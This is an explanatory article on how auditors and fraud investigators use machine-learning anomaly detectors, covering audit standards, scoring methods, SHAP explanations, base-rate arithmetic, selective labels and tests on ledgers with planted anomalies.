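# Human oversight of machine-learning anomaly detection in auditing and fraud detection

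## How auditors and fraud investigators use anomaly flags

In auditing and fraud work, anomaly detection means using software to search a large set of financial records for the few that depart from the pattern of the rest, so that a person can examine them. The records may be entries in a company's books, card payments or claims for a state benefit. An anomaly may turn out to be innocent, an error or a fraud. A flag is an item that a model's score or a fixed rule has selected for human review. Auditors used rule-based flags long before machine learning, and most still do, but models now score the same records alongside the rules.

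### What an audit promises

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an external auditor, an accountant independent of the company, gives an opinion on them. The International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 200* describes the purpose of an audit as raising the confidence that users can place in the accounts. The auditor seeks "reasonable assurance" that the accounts as a whole are free from material misstatement. This assurance is high but not absolute, because most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. A misstatement is a difference between what the accounts report and what the accounting rules require, whether from error or fraud. It is material if, alone or together with others, it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Auditors are not responsible for finding immaterial misstatements,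 so a tool can flag hundreds of real anomalies without finding any that affect the opinion.

Accounts are built from journal entries. A journal entry records one transaction or adjustment, with at least one debit line and one credit line that balance. Each line names an account and an amount, and the entry usually includes dates, the user who posted it and a short description. Together, the entries make up the general ledger.

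A hypothetical entry debits vehicle costs and credits cash for €1,800. A clerk who otherwise posts only sales invoices entered it on a Saturday evening, 23 days after the date on the receipt, and left the description blank. The entry would look the same in the ledger under three different explanations. Perhaps a garage repaired a van for cash and the receipt surfaced late, while the usual bookkeeper was away. Perhaps the money bought a trailer, which should have been recorded as an asset, not a running cost. Or perhaps nobody repaired anything, and the entry hides €1,800 missing from the cash box.

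The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's fraud standard, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), explains that material fraud often involves inappropriate or unauthorised journal entries. Management override is a particular risk, because controls that stop a clerk may not stop a finance director. Automation reduces accidental error but does not remove this risk, since a manager can still change the amounts that a system posts, sometimes with little visible trace. The standard treats the risk as present in every company, so auditors must test the appropriateness of journal entries even if they believe the managers are honest. They must select entries made at the end of the reporting period, when fraudulent ones often appear, and decide whether to test entries from the rest of the year too.

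This procedure, journal entry testing, predates the revised standard, which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. In its announcement, the IAASB (2025) linked the revision to global scrutiny of the auditor's role in detecting fraud. The revised standard allows automated tools but doesn't require them. It also lists anomaly detection over a whole population as one way to make an audit less predictable, since staff who know the usual tests can more easily conceal fraud.

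### From the ledger to the audit file

The auditor first needs the whole ledger from the client's system. No method can flag a missing entry, so the IAASB requires evidence that the set of entries is complete, including "top-side" adjustments that managers make directly to the reported figures. An auditor who fears manipulation may extract the data directly instead of accepting a file from the client.

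The choice of fields also matters. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, used four real client ledgers of 3,461 to 279,975 postings. The exports included the account, the contra account (the other side of the posting), the amount, the tax code, the user and the payment period, but not the time of posting or a link from a payment to the invoice it settled. A detector running on those files could not have used the vehicle entry's Saturday evening posting time.

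Next the auditor applies rules, a model or both. In *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026) ran four typical rules on an artificial ledger for a company trading in garden tools. The rules flagged the 1,000 largest entries, cash payments above €1,500, entries made about ten days or more after the document date, and entries made at weekends or outside working hours. Every rule except, presumably, the one on size would flag the vehicle entry. Such rules encode what auditors already know, and the fraud standard also lists seldom-used accounts, people who do not normally make entries, late postings with little explanation, and round numbers as warning signs. A model scores each entry by comparing it with the others, and the auditor sorts the ledger by score and reads from the top.

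How far down the list an auditor reads depends on the review budget, the number of flagged items that people have time to examine. A budget of 100 postings covers 2.9 percent of the smallest of those four client ledgers and 0.04 percent of the largest. Auditors read entries below the cutoff only if something other than the model's ranking gives them a reason to. According to the client-ledger study by Gronewald and colleagues, IAASB guidance from 2023 accepts that auditors follow up only some of the items their tools flag.

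For an entry above the cutoff, the auditor turns to traditional methods. The auditor asks the clerk and the clerk's supervisor what happened, obtains the receipt, and considers whether the business reason holds up and whether the entry reflects what took place. If the two people give inconsistent answers or the receipt looks altered, the auditor has to investigate further. Much depends on the auditor's effort, which no model can supply. For example, telephoning the garage takes longer than glancing at a scanned receipt but provides far better evidence.

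Finally, the auditor records the test, the evidence and the conclusion in the audit file. The auditor may conclude that the entry is in order, that it is an error for the client to correct, or that it raises a suspicion of fraud, although auditors do not decide whether fraud has legally occurred. Under the IAASB standard, an auditor who suspects fraud makes inquiries of management, ordinarily at least one level above the people who seem to be involved. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, the engagement partner, who leads the audit, must then decide whether the team needs to do more work. A €1,800 entry would hardly matter for its size, but it could matter a good deal if the finance director had ordered it, because the auditor would have to reconsider everything else the director had vouched for.

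### Four ways to score an entry

Every model takes an entry as a row of numbers. Amounts and delays are already numbers. One-hot encoding is the usual way to convert accounts and users. It gives each account, for example, its own column, with a 1 if the entry uses that account and a 0 if it doesn't. In the garden-tool study, each entry became a row of 92 numbers. An anomaly detector is a model that scores these rows by how unusual they are. It is unsupervised if it learns without labelled cases, as the isolation forest, the nearest-neighbour detector and the autoencoder all do.

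An isolation forest measures how few random cuts it takes to separate an entry from the others. *RIFT* (2026) sets out the procedure. The algorithm draws a random subsample of the ledger, chooses a column at random, chooses a random value between the lowest and highest in that column, and divides the entries there. It repeats this within each part until every entry stands alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth. A cut at 20 days' delay might leave the vehicle entry among a handful of late postings, and a cut on the user column might then leave it alone, after two steps. The algorithm averages the number of steps, $h(x)$, over many trees and converts the average into a score:

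$$s(x) = 2^{-\mathbb{E}[h(x)]/c(\psi)}$$

Here $\psi$ is the subsample size and $c(\psi)$ is the expected path length for a subsample of that size. With 256 entries per tree, the setting in the client-ledger study, $c$ is about 10.2. An entry with an average path length of 10.2 scores 0.5, and one with an average of 5 scores about 0.71. *Enhancing Claim Classification with Feature Extraction from Anomaly-Detection-Derived Routine and Peculiarity Profiles* (2022) points out that this method skips the first step of most other detectors, which model normal records and then look for records that don't fit.

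A nearest-neighbour detector treats each row as a point and scores it by its distance to nearby points. Gronewald and colleagues used the distance to the fifth-nearest other row. A routine sales invoice has hundreds of nearly identical rows, so its distance is close to zero. The fifth-nearest row to the vehicle entry might be a repair that the usual bookkeeper entered promptly and paid by bank transfer. That repair would differ in user, delay and contra account, so the distance would be large. However, every row in a group of six or more identical rows scores zero, because its fifth-nearest row is identical to it. If someone made the same false entry six times, with every recorded field the same, each copy would therefore look normal.

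An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and learns to reproduce it. The network in the garden-tool study reduced 92 numbers to 3 and then rebuilt the 92. It can preserve only what is common in the ledger, so it might rebuild the vehicle entry with the usual bookkeeper and a short delay. The score is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the original row and the rebuilt one. This error has no natural cut-off. Gronewald and colleagues flagged everything above the 99th percentile, which in a ledger of 51,076 entries means about 511 flags, regardless of how many entries are fraudulent.

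A supervised fraud model learns from past cases that people have labelled fraudulent or legitimate, and predicts the label of a new case. A common type, gradient-boosted trees, adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. The vehicle entry would score high if earlier confirmed frauds included late cash expenses with no text, but it might score low, however odd it looked, if those frauds all concerned invented suppliers. The main obstacle to using these models in auditing is the lack of labels, because genuine misstatements are rare and almost nobody has labelled them.

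These four scores are on different scales, and those from the isolation forest, the nearest-neighbour detector and the autoencoder are not probabilities of fraud.

### Counting hits and errors

When the true status of every ledger item is known, the items can be sorted into four cells by whether they were flagged and whether they are anomalous. This is possible in the garden-tool study because Gronewald and colleagues built the ledger and planted 573 anomalies in it. The counts below are for the four rules combined, before any model is applied.

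| | Planted anomaly | Ordinary entry | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 573 (hits) | 10,019 (false alarms) | 10,592 |
| Not flagged | 0 (misses) | 40,484 (correctly left alone) | 40,484 |
| Total | 573 | 50,503 | 51,076 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are what the reviewer is looking for, here 573 out of 10,592, or 5.4 percent. The false-alarm share is the remaining 94.6 percent of flags. Recall is the share of the items being looked for that are flagged. It is 100 percent here, but this doesn't show that the rules catch every anomaly, because the researchers planted anomalies only among entries that the rules already caught. The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that are flagged, here 10,019 out of 50,503, or 19.8 percent.

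The false positive rate is the share of innocent entries that are flagged, while the false-alarm share is the share of flags that fall on innocent entries. The two are easy to confuse, and some audit studies call the false-alarm share the false positive rate. A manager who hears of a 20 percent false positive rate may think that four in five flags are correct, when in this ledger fewer than one in eighteen is. The two figures differ because innocent entries vastly outnumber the others.

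Precision at a given review budget counts only the items reviewed, and the budget also limits recall. A reviewer who reads 100 entries from this ledger can find at most 17.5 percent of its 573 anomalies, even with a perfect ranking. Low recall may therefore reflect limited review time rather than a poor model.

Outside experiments, nobody can fill in the whole table, because reviewers learn the truth, at best, only about the items they choose to examine, and they examine almost none of the unflagged entries. This is called the problem of selective labels, and it can make error rates calculated from the examined items misleading.

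### Auditors, bank analysts and caseworkers

The same arithmetic applies to bank payments and welfare claims, but reviewing those flags is different work from auditing. A financial-statement auditor looks back over a finished period, one client at a time, and can spend hours on an entry that seems to warrant it. A false alarm wastes audit time and may lose some of the client's goodwill, while an undetected misstatement can hurt investors, lenders and employees who relied on the accounts, often years later.

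Bank fraud analysts receive alerts throughout the day. They typically have minutes to review each one and may have to decide before the money leaves. A mistaken flag can mean that a customer's card is declined at a till or a house deposit does not arrive on time. If analysts miss a fraud, either the customer or the bank bears the loss. Analysts have an advantage over auditors because customers complain when money disappears. These complaints provide many labels, though imperfect ones, which is a large part of why supervised models suit banks better than audit firms.

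A benefits caseworker usually handles fewer cases than a card-fraud desk, and each can take days or weeks while the office requests documents and waits for replies. The claimant may be living on the payment, so if the office suspends it because of a flag, an innocent person can fall behind on rent before anyone has read the file. When the office misses a fraud, the loss to public funds is spread thinly over taxpayers. A proportion of false alarms that is a nuisance in an audit can therefore cause serious injustice in benefits cases.

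### Scepticism and oversight

Auditors should review flags with professional scepticism, which IFAC's text of the general standard defines as an attitude that includes "a questioning mind", alertness to signs of misstatement and a critical assessment of evidence. IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025), a non-binding staff paper, repeats the definition and explains how the revised fraud standard tries to strengthen scepticism. Under the old wording, auditors had to stay sceptical despite their past experience of managers' honesty. The board deleted the reference to that experience because it was concerned that mentioning it might weaken scepticism. The staff think automated tools may help an auditor challenge management but do not replace scepticism or judgment.

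The definition is mostly about attitude, but sceptical action is what protects the users of accounts. This means acting on a doubt, such as by extending a test, questioning a manager or getting evidence from outside the company. An auditor with forty flags left and a deadline on Monday may find the garage receipt unconvincing and still tick the entry off. Another may have no doubts and ring the garage only because the audit programme requires it. The fraud standard also requires action. The auditor must investigate inconsistent answers and doubtful documents, and design tests that are not biased towards confirming what management claims. But those duties begin with somebody noticing the inconsistency or believing that the document may be false. The number of doubts auditors report would therefore be weak evidence of how many they pursue.

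"Human oversight" is a looser term, and people use it for at least three activities. The most visible is reviewing each flag, in which a person looks at the vehicle entry and decides what it means. The second is supervising the system, often done by different people. They choose the fields and the cut-off, check that the extraction was complete, test the model on known cases and look at samples of what it left unflagged. The third is answering for the result, in which a named person or institution has to justify the outcome and bear the consequences if it was wrong.

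An organisation can have one of these without the others. A junior auditor may carefully review 100 flags without anyone noticing that the file left out the top-side adjustments, so the review covered the wrong population. A bank may monitor its model closely and still give analysts too little time to disagree with it. The IAASB standard makes the engagement partner responsible for part of the supervision. The partner must ensure that the team has the necessary skills and enough time, and must direct and review its work in line with any fraud risks identified. Neither the partner nor anyone else on the team will have read most of the ledger.

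## What an anomaly score can and cannot establish

An anomaly score measures how much an entry differs from the others in the file. It does not show whether somebody did something wrong, which is what a reviewer who opens a flagged entry usually wants to know.

A hypothetical machine-parts wholesaler has a sales system that posts almost all of its revenue automatically, during the day, in amounts below €20,000. At 23:40 on 30 December, a user logged in as "mkeller" manually posts an entry that debits trade receivables (the money customers owe) and credits revenue for €480,000, with the description "Q4 adj." A detector with access to those fields would probably rank the entry among the most anomalous in the ledger.

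### Five claims about one entry

Someone could draw five conclusions from this flag, each of which needs its own evidence: that the entry is unusual relative to this data, that it breaks a rule, that it is a misstatement, that the misstatement was intentional, and that Keller is responsible.

The score supports only the claim that the entry is unusual relative to particular records, columns and methods. The same entry might be ordinary in the ledger of a shipyard that sells four vessels a year and books each sale by hand. The auditor also has to check the data extraction, because a server set to another time zone could make a mid-afternoon posting look like a late-night one. Entries can also be rare for mundane reasons. Gronewald and colleagues found that, on a public artificial ledger, at least 96 of the top 100 entries from each of five detectors were normal postings to seldom-used accounts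 such as wages, rent and utilities.

To show that the entry breaks a rule, the auditor has to check it against the rule itself. If the wholesaler's policy requires a second approver for manual revenue entries above €50,000, for example, the auditor compares the policy in force on 30 December with the approval record. A rule-based flag comes closer to showing a breach than a model's score does, but many of the rules in journal entry testing are rules of thumb, and no accounting rule forbids posting revenue at 23:40. Even a real breach does not show that the amount is wrong. The IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Support Material Related to Technology* (2023), a set of answers for auditors who use automated tools, distinguishes a control deviation, where a check did not work as it should, from a misstatement.

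Whether the entry is a misstatement depends on what the wholesaler sold, to whom and when. The auditor needs the contract, the delivery record, the customer's confirmation of what it bought and owes, and perhaps the January bank statement. Outside evidence matters most, since whoever posted a false entry could also have written the internal documents. A real sale can still be recorded in the wrong year. For example, if the contract transfers ownership on delivery and the parts left the warehouse on 3 January, the revenue belongs to the next period.

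Under the IAASB's fraud standard, fraud differs from error in being intentional, and it must also involve deception to obtain an unjust or illegal advantage. The figures would be the same whether an accountant booked a sale early because she misread a delivery date or because the sales team was €400,000 short of its target. To tell fraud from error, the auditor can question the accountant, the warehouse and the sales staff separately, read their messages, look up the bonus terms and check whether the same thing happened last December. Sometimes this isn't enough. According to the standard, it is difficult to determine whether a misstatement in a matter of judgment, such as an accounting estimate, comes from fraud or error.

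Finally, the user field identifies a login, which several people may share. The standard lists shared logins and altered user identities among the ways managers override controls. Access logs may show which device posted the entry, and staff rosters may show whether Keller was at work. The standard treats switched-off logs as a possible sign of fraud in itself. Even if Keller typed the entry, the finance director may have told her that the customer had signed. The auditor therefore needs to know who gave the instruction, who approved the entry and what each of them knew.

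A higher score may make it more likely that something is wrong, if wrongful entries are unusual more often than innocent ones. It can't replace a missing delivery record or show what Keller was thinking.

### Four causes, one score

At least four quite different events could have produced the entry.

| Cause | How it produces the entry | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| System migration | The company replaces its sales system, the transfer to the ledger fails, and Keller posts a batch of invoices as one total after the old system shuts down. | The project's error log, and a list of invoices that adds up to €480,000 and appears nowhere else in the ledger |
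| New employee | Keller started in December, does not know the sales system and posts a large invoice straight to the ledger. | Her start date and training record, the invoice, and a check on whether the sales system posted the same sale again |
| Genuine large sale | A customer signs an unusually large order and collects the goods that evening, and the sales system rejects the amount. | The signed contract, the delivery record, the customer's confirmation and its payment |
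| Fraud | The sales director is short of a target and has Keller record a sale that never took place. | No delivery, a customer who denies the order, a reversal in January, and messages about the target |

The new employee's entry could be correct, or it could accidentally count one sale twice. The fraudulent entry might also have a contract and an invoice, if the director forged them.

All four events leave the same row in the ledger, with the same accounts, amount, time, user and description. A detector computes its score from that row and the rows it compares it with, so if the rest of the ledger is the same, the score is the same. Suppose an auditor is weighing two causes, $A$ and $B$, after seeing the row $x$. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

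$$\frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(B \mid x)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(x \mid A)}{P(x \mid B)}$$

If both causes are equally likely to produce this row, the last ratio is 1 and the row doesn't change the odds. In practice the ratio will rarely be exactly 1, and the rest of the ledger may help distinguish the causes. A failed migration would probably leave dozens of odd entries in December, and a false sale might have a matching reversal in January. But an auditor has to look for those patterns, or somebody has to encode them in the data.

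A better detector that uses the same columns has the same limitation. A supervised fraud model might estimate from similar past entries that this one has a 30 percent chance of being fraudulent. That estimate would be useful, but the model would give the same 30 percent to both the genuine sale and the false one.

Adding columns helps, since one showing whether a delivery preceded the invoice would separate some false sales from real ones. However, much of the evidence that decides whether a sale was recorded correctly is rarely in any column. The IAASB's fraud standard suggests asking customers to confirm the terms of their contracts and the absence of side agreements, which are arrangements outside the main contract that change its effect. Perhaps the wholesaler's customer ordered and received €480,000 of parts, but has a letter from the sales director allowing it to return everything until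 March. The invoice, delivery record and balance owed would all be authentic, but the revenue might still be wrong. The standard notes that such terms are often poorly documented, and also suggests asking sales staff and in-house lawyers about unusual conditions near the year end.

Business changes that might explain an anomaly are easier to discover, but they may not rule out fraud. The IAASB's 2023 guidance describes an auditor who compares monthly sales by product line with the previous year and finds some of them higher than expected. The sales director says that a new bonus plan rewarded sales of certain lines. The auditor then inspects the plan and compares it with the unusual months and products. The plan may well explain the pattern, but staff who want a bonus can either sell more or invent sales. In the example, learning about the plan may increase the auditor's assessed risk of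 fictitious sales.

### Explanations of the score

Many detection systems now show the reviewer which features of an entry raised its score. The most common method is SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, which borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It splits the score $f(x)$ into a baseline and a contribution from each feature:

$$f(x) = \varphi_0 + \sum_i \varphi_i$$

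Suppose the detector uses only two features of Keller's entry, its late hour and its manual posting. The average score in the ledger is 0.45. The expected score is 0.55 given only the late hour, 0.60 given only the manual posting, and 0.72 given both. The hour therefore adds 0.10 if it is considered first and 0.12 if it is considered second, for an average of 0.11. The manual posting adds 0.15 or 0.17, for an average of 0.16. The ledger average plus these two contributions equals the entry's score of 0.72.

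The auditor now knows why the score is high. But the calculation uses only the model and the data, so the genuine sale and the false sale would receive the same explanation as well as the same score. A side agreement that nobody entered as data cannot appear in a SHAP chart. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) lists as one of the method's properties that a feature missing from the input has no impact.

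*Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) describes the same problem in cryptocurrency payments. When a SHAP chart attributes a flag to a high value, the transfer may be a wealthy customer's legitimate payment, a theft, or layering, in which launderers move money through a chain of transactions to hide its origin. The paper also objects that SHAP treats features separately, although laundering often shows only in the relation between payments. This objection is slightly too strong, because SHAP can credit a relation if someone has encoded it as a feature. The paper's alternative is to display the path the money took. Investigators can learn more from a path, but they still need other evidence to learn why someone sent the money along it.

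In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions*, Lodhi (2026) combines an isolation forest with SHAP and concludes that the explanations turn model outputs into "actionable audit findings". Lodhi tested the system on 10,000 artificial transactions with four features (amount, hour, frequency and change of location) and gave 500 of them extreme values. The detector reached 91 percent precision and 88 percent recall, and amount contributed most to the scores. These results show that the system could find extreme values and identify which features they were in. They don't show that an explanation can reveal a business reason or a culprit, because the artificial transactions had neither. Five professionals with audit and compliance experience rated the explanations 4.3 out of 5 on average, but the study did not report whether they reached correct conclusions.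 Controlled experiments provide better evidence of whether explanations help reviewers.

SHAP can also mislead about the model itself. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some models and inputs, exact Shapley values give credit to a feature that is irrelevant to the prediction and none to one that is relevant. The proof does not establish how often this happens in fraud detection. Correlated features cause a more ordinary problem. If people at the wholesaler tend to post by hand late in the evening, the credit given to the hour depends on whether the software fills in the features it treats as unknown from the whole ledger or only from other late entries. According to *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), ignoring such correlations when filling them in may produce incorrect explanations. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with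 Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that repairs add complications, such as the need for causal reasoning.

People tend to read any explanation causally, as *Causal Shapley Values* also points out. "Late hour, +0.11" is easily taken to mean that the late hour is part of what went wrong. Methods for tracing an outlier to its cause do exist, but they start from more information. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) describes one that begins with a given causal structure, a map of which variables influence which others. For each variable $x_j$, the analyst calculates how far it departs from what its direct causes predict:

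$$z_j = x_j - f_j(\text{direct causes of } x_j)$$

A step that departs sharply from what the earlier steps predict is a likely origin of the outlier. If deliveries normally lead to invoices and invoices to revenue, an invoice without a delivery would be a break at the invoicing step. *Causal-Copilot* (2025), a program that automates causal analysis, offers SHAP and root-cause tracing as separate tools, and the tracing relies on a causal graph. An auditor would need data on deliveries and would have to supply or infer the graph for the client. Even then, the break could come from a forged sale or a lost delivery note.

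### When almost every entry is innocent

A score can't establish what happened in a single entry, but flags might still be right most of the time. That depends heavily on how common wrongdoing is.

Suppose a ledger has 100,000 entries, 50 of them wrongful, and a detector has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. The detector flags 45 of the wrongful entries and about 1,000 of the 99,950 legitimate ones. The auditor receives about 1,045 flags, and the precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 4 percent.

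The same calculation in odds shows how much work the flag has done:

$$\underbrace{\frac{50}{99{,}950}}_{\text{odds before}} \times \underbrace{\frac{0.90}{0.01}}_{\text{effect of the flag}} \approx \frac{1}{2{,}000} \times 90 \approx 0.045$$

The flag multiplies the odds of wrongdoing by 90, which is strong evidence by most standards. But the odds started at about 1 in 2,000, so a flagged entry is still much more likely to be innocent than wrongful.

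If a reviewer then examines every flagged entry, she might recognise half of the fraudulent ones and correctly clear 95 percent of the innocent ones. She would find about 22 frauds, but she would also judge about 50 of the roughly 1,000 innocent entries to be fraudulent. Although 93 percent of her judgements would be correct, about two-thirds of the entries she judged fraudulent would be innocent. Of the 50 entries that were actually fraudulent, five were never flagged and she would clear another 22 or 23.

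Her verdict multiplies the odds by 10, from 0.045 to 0.45, because she judges 50 percent of wrongful flagged entries to be wrongful, and 5 percent of innocent ones. To reach 95 percent confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, she would need further evidence that is about 42 times as likely to appear if the entry is wrongful as if it is innocent. A customer's written statement that it never ordered the parts might be that strong, but a clerk's nervous answer would not be.

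The next table changes only the number of wrongful entries. The detector and reviewer keep the same error rates, and the fractions are averages.

| Wrongful entries in ledger | True flags | False flags | Precision | Frauds the reviewer finds | Innocent entries she condemns | Share of condemned entries that are wrongful |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 4.5 | 1,000 | 0.4% | 2.25 | 50 | 4% |
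| 50 | 45 | 1,000 | 4% | 22.5 | 50 | 31% |
| 500 | 450 | 995 | 31% | 225 | 50 | 82% |

The reviewer condemns about the same number of innocent entries however many wrongful ones there are. Her adverse findings are therefore right about four times in five at a company with 500 wrongful entries, but almost always wrong at a company with 5. An auditor doesn't know beforehand which sort of company the client is, and can't easily tell from the number of flags, which rises only from about 1,004 to 1,445 as the number of wrongful entries rises from 5 to 500.

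### Fraud that looks normal

The calculation above assumes that 90 percent of wrongful entries look unusual enough to receive a flag. Some frauds hardly look unusual at all.

A fraud can be so common that it becomes part of the pattern a detector learns. If the wholesaler's managers invent 40 ordinary-sized sales on each of 250 working days, 10,000 of the ledger's 100,000 entries are false. A detector trained on this ledger learns the false sales along with the real ones. The entry that stands out might then be an honest correction by an employee who has noticed a problem. Managers can produce the same effect by altering software. The IAASB's fraud standard mentions changes to an application's logic, which could make every automatic posting wrong in the same way.

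Collusion can make both the entry and the evidence behind it look ordinary. A purchasing manager might approve inflated invoices from a supplier who pays him a share of the excess. The usual people post and approve the entries, the goods arrive, and the supplier confirms the balance if the auditor asks. The IAASB standard warns that collusion may lead an auditor to believe that evidence is persuasive when it is false.

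People who know the tests can also design a fraud to pass them. The sales director could replace Keller's €480,000 entry with 32 false sales of €15,000 each, posted on weekday mornings with complete descriptions. He could also deliberately leave transactions unrecorded, which the standard lists among the ways of concealing fraud. An unrecorded debt gets no anomaly score because the data has no row for it.

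What auditors can conclude about unflagged entries depends on the detector's recall for the kind of fraud being committed. With 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate, the absence of a flag cuts the odds of wrongdoing to about a tenth of what they were. If recall for that kind of fraud is zero, the absence of a flag leaves the odds practically unchanged. The ledger would look equally reassuring in both cases. Overall recall can hide this difference. Tests on ledgers with planted anomalies have shown that a detector may find nearly all anomalies of one type and almost none of another.

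The IAASB's guidance therefore tells auditors to obtain enough evidence about the unflagged items as well, either from other parts of the audit or from separate procedures. It notes that misstatements may remain even after a tool has processed a whole population. For example, the tool may not address missing entries or management override, or someone may have "cleansed" the data beforehand by removing records that looked erroneous. ISCA's *AGS 13*, guidance from Singapore's accountancy institute, states that an audit opinion still gives only reasonable assurance when the auditor can test 100 percent of a population.

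### Selective labels

A firm's record of what reviewers found is an unreliable guide to its detector's real error rates, because it covers only the items that somebody chose to examine. This is called the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart-disease prediction, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long known a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients receive the definitive test for a disease. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists financial auditing among the affected fields.

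In the example with 50 wrongful entries, the reviewer judged about 72 of the 1,045 flagged entries to be wrongful. Precision calculated from the auditor's records would therefore be 7 percent, when the true figure is 4 percent. Every fraud in the records came from a flag, so recall calculated from them would be 100 percent, even if another 5,000 wrongful entries were among the unflagged ones.

Reading a random sample of unflagged entries would help, but it would only loosely bound recall. Five of the 98,955 unflagged entries are wrongful, so a sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none. From that result, the reviewer could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 300 wrongful entries remain, which means true recall could be anywhere from about 13 percent upwards. Even that range assumes that the reviewer would recognise every wrongful entry in the sample, and this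 reviewer misses half of those she sees.

Statistical corrections need assumptions that auditing often violates. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can generally give only a range for the quantities of interest when decision-makers use information outside the recorded data. To obtain a single estimate, it assumes that selection is unrelated to the true outcome among cases with the same recorded features, and that every kind of case has some chance of being selected and some chance of being left out. The first assumption fails if an audit partner picks entries because of an uncomfortable meeting with the finance director, and the second fails under a fixed cut-off, because entries below it have no chance of review. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue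 that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything relevant. They propose using cases on which experts decide consistently, but in auditing this could build into the model any blind spot that auditors share.

An audit firm knows more about its false alarms than about its misses, but a bank can have the opposite gap in its records. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) observes that when a fraud system classifies a payment as fraudulent, its operators never verify the label, whereas they eventually learn whether a payment they let through was fraudulent. A bank that blocks payments automatically may therefore have a reasonable count of the frauds it missed but a poor count of the honest customers it stopped.

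### Flags as a guide to attention

Defenders of anomaly detection can accept all of this and still reasonably argue that flags are meant to help auditors decide where to look first, not to prove anything. In the ledger with 50 wrongful entries, the 1,045 flagged entries include 45 of them, while an auditor who read 1,045 entries at random would find about 0.5 on average. Precision of 4 percent is far too low to prove that a flagged entry is wrongful, but the flags still make the search much more efficient. Gronewald and colleagues similarly say that an entry on a rule-based list is not automatically a fraud or even an anomaly.

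The reply works best when auditors use flags to plan the audit. The IAASB's guidance distinguishes this use from testing for misstatements. At the planning stage, an auditor may not need to pursue every unusual item, because the purpose is to learn where the risks are. An auditor who uses the tool to detect misstatements must either investigate the items that indicate one or have a reasonable basis for testing only some of them. The guidance permits testing a representative sample of similar items. The 100 highest-scoring items are not a representative sample, so an auditor who reads only those learns little about the other 945 flags. The guidance also doesn't allow auditors to change a tool's settings just to reduce the work, and an auditor who runs out of time is supposed to revise the audit plan.

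The reply holds outside planning only if three conditions are met. The person who receives the flag must have the means and the time to obtain the contract, call the customer or see the access logs. Other procedures must cover the frauds that look normal. And nothing serious should happen to anyone because of the flag alone. An auditor's request for a delivery record takes ten minutes of Keller's time. If a benefits office with the same error rates suspended every flagged payment before investigating, it would cut off about 1,000 innocent claimants to stop 45 wrongful claims.

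## Detector error rates in tests on ledgers with known anomalies

Researchers cannot measure a detector's recall from an audit firm's records, so they test detectors on ledgers in which they have planted anomalies. They alter some real entries, or write a program that generates a whole ledger, and keep a list of the anomalous entries. They can then count every hit, false alarm and miss. These counts are exact but cover only the kinds of anomaly the researchers thought of.

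### Early autoencoders and what followed

In 2017, Schreyer and colleagues trained deep autoencoders on journal entries from company accounting systems and planted two kinds of anomaly. Global anomalies have a rare value in some field, such as an account that almost nobody uses. Local anomalies combine common values in a rare way, such as an entry in the payroll account by a user who normally posts sales. Gronewald and colleagues, reviewing earlier work in their garden-tool study, report that one of the autoencoders outperformed several older methods.

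Schultz and Tropmann-Frick (2020) compared autoencoders with external auditors on one company's ledger for one year. They trained separate autoencoders on the entries for different accounts, then checked whether these picked out the same entries that the auditors had tagged as anomalous. They also reviewed by hand the entries that only the autoencoders had picked out. This comparison is closer to audit practice than a test with planted anomalies. But an auditor can overlook a false entry or tag an honest one, so a disagreement does not show whether the auditor or the autoencoder was wrong.

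Later researchers tried other kinds of autoencoder, supervised models and eventually language models. In their October 2026 client-ledger study, Gronewald and colleagues observe that most of this work used a single organisation's data, planted a few kinds of anomaly and scored each detector on its ranking of the whole ledger. Such a score is of little use to an auditor who will read only 100 entries, and who cares more about how many of them are anomalies and whether those anomalies are all of the same kind.

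### Planting anomalies in real ledgers

The four client ledgers came from DATEV, a German supplier of accounting software. For their main test, Gronewald and colleagues altered 1.5 percent of the postings in each ledger. They gave some postings an extreme amount and others an extreme payment period. In others they replaced the account or the contra account with one that appeared nowhere else in the ledger. The rest paired an account and a contra account that were both in regular use but never together. All other fields in the altered postings kept their real values. The researchers fixed the settings in advance and did not tune any detector using their knowledge of which postings were altered, since an auditor would not have that knowledge.

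The researchers made their anomalies unusual in a defined way, whereas fraud can look entirely ordinary, like the sales director's 32 small false sales. Even in the hardest version of the test, an extreme amount was as unusual as the top 0.1 percent of amounts in the ledger, and in the main test it was twice that far from the typical amount. A detector's recall could therefore be far higher for planted anomalies than for fraud, although careless fraud might be easier to detect than a mildly unusual payment period.

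Real ledgers also contain errors, and perhaps frauds, that nobody has labelled. The test treats these as ordinary entries, so it counts a false alarm when a detector flags one. Precision measured on the client ledgers is therefore a lower bound, and how far it falls below the true figure is unknown because nobody examined the supposed false alarms. An artificial ledger avoids this problem because the program that generates it labels every entry, but its ordinary entries are simpler than real ones. The garden-tool company in the hybrid study has six accountants and a fixed price list, and its books contain no discounts or returned goods.

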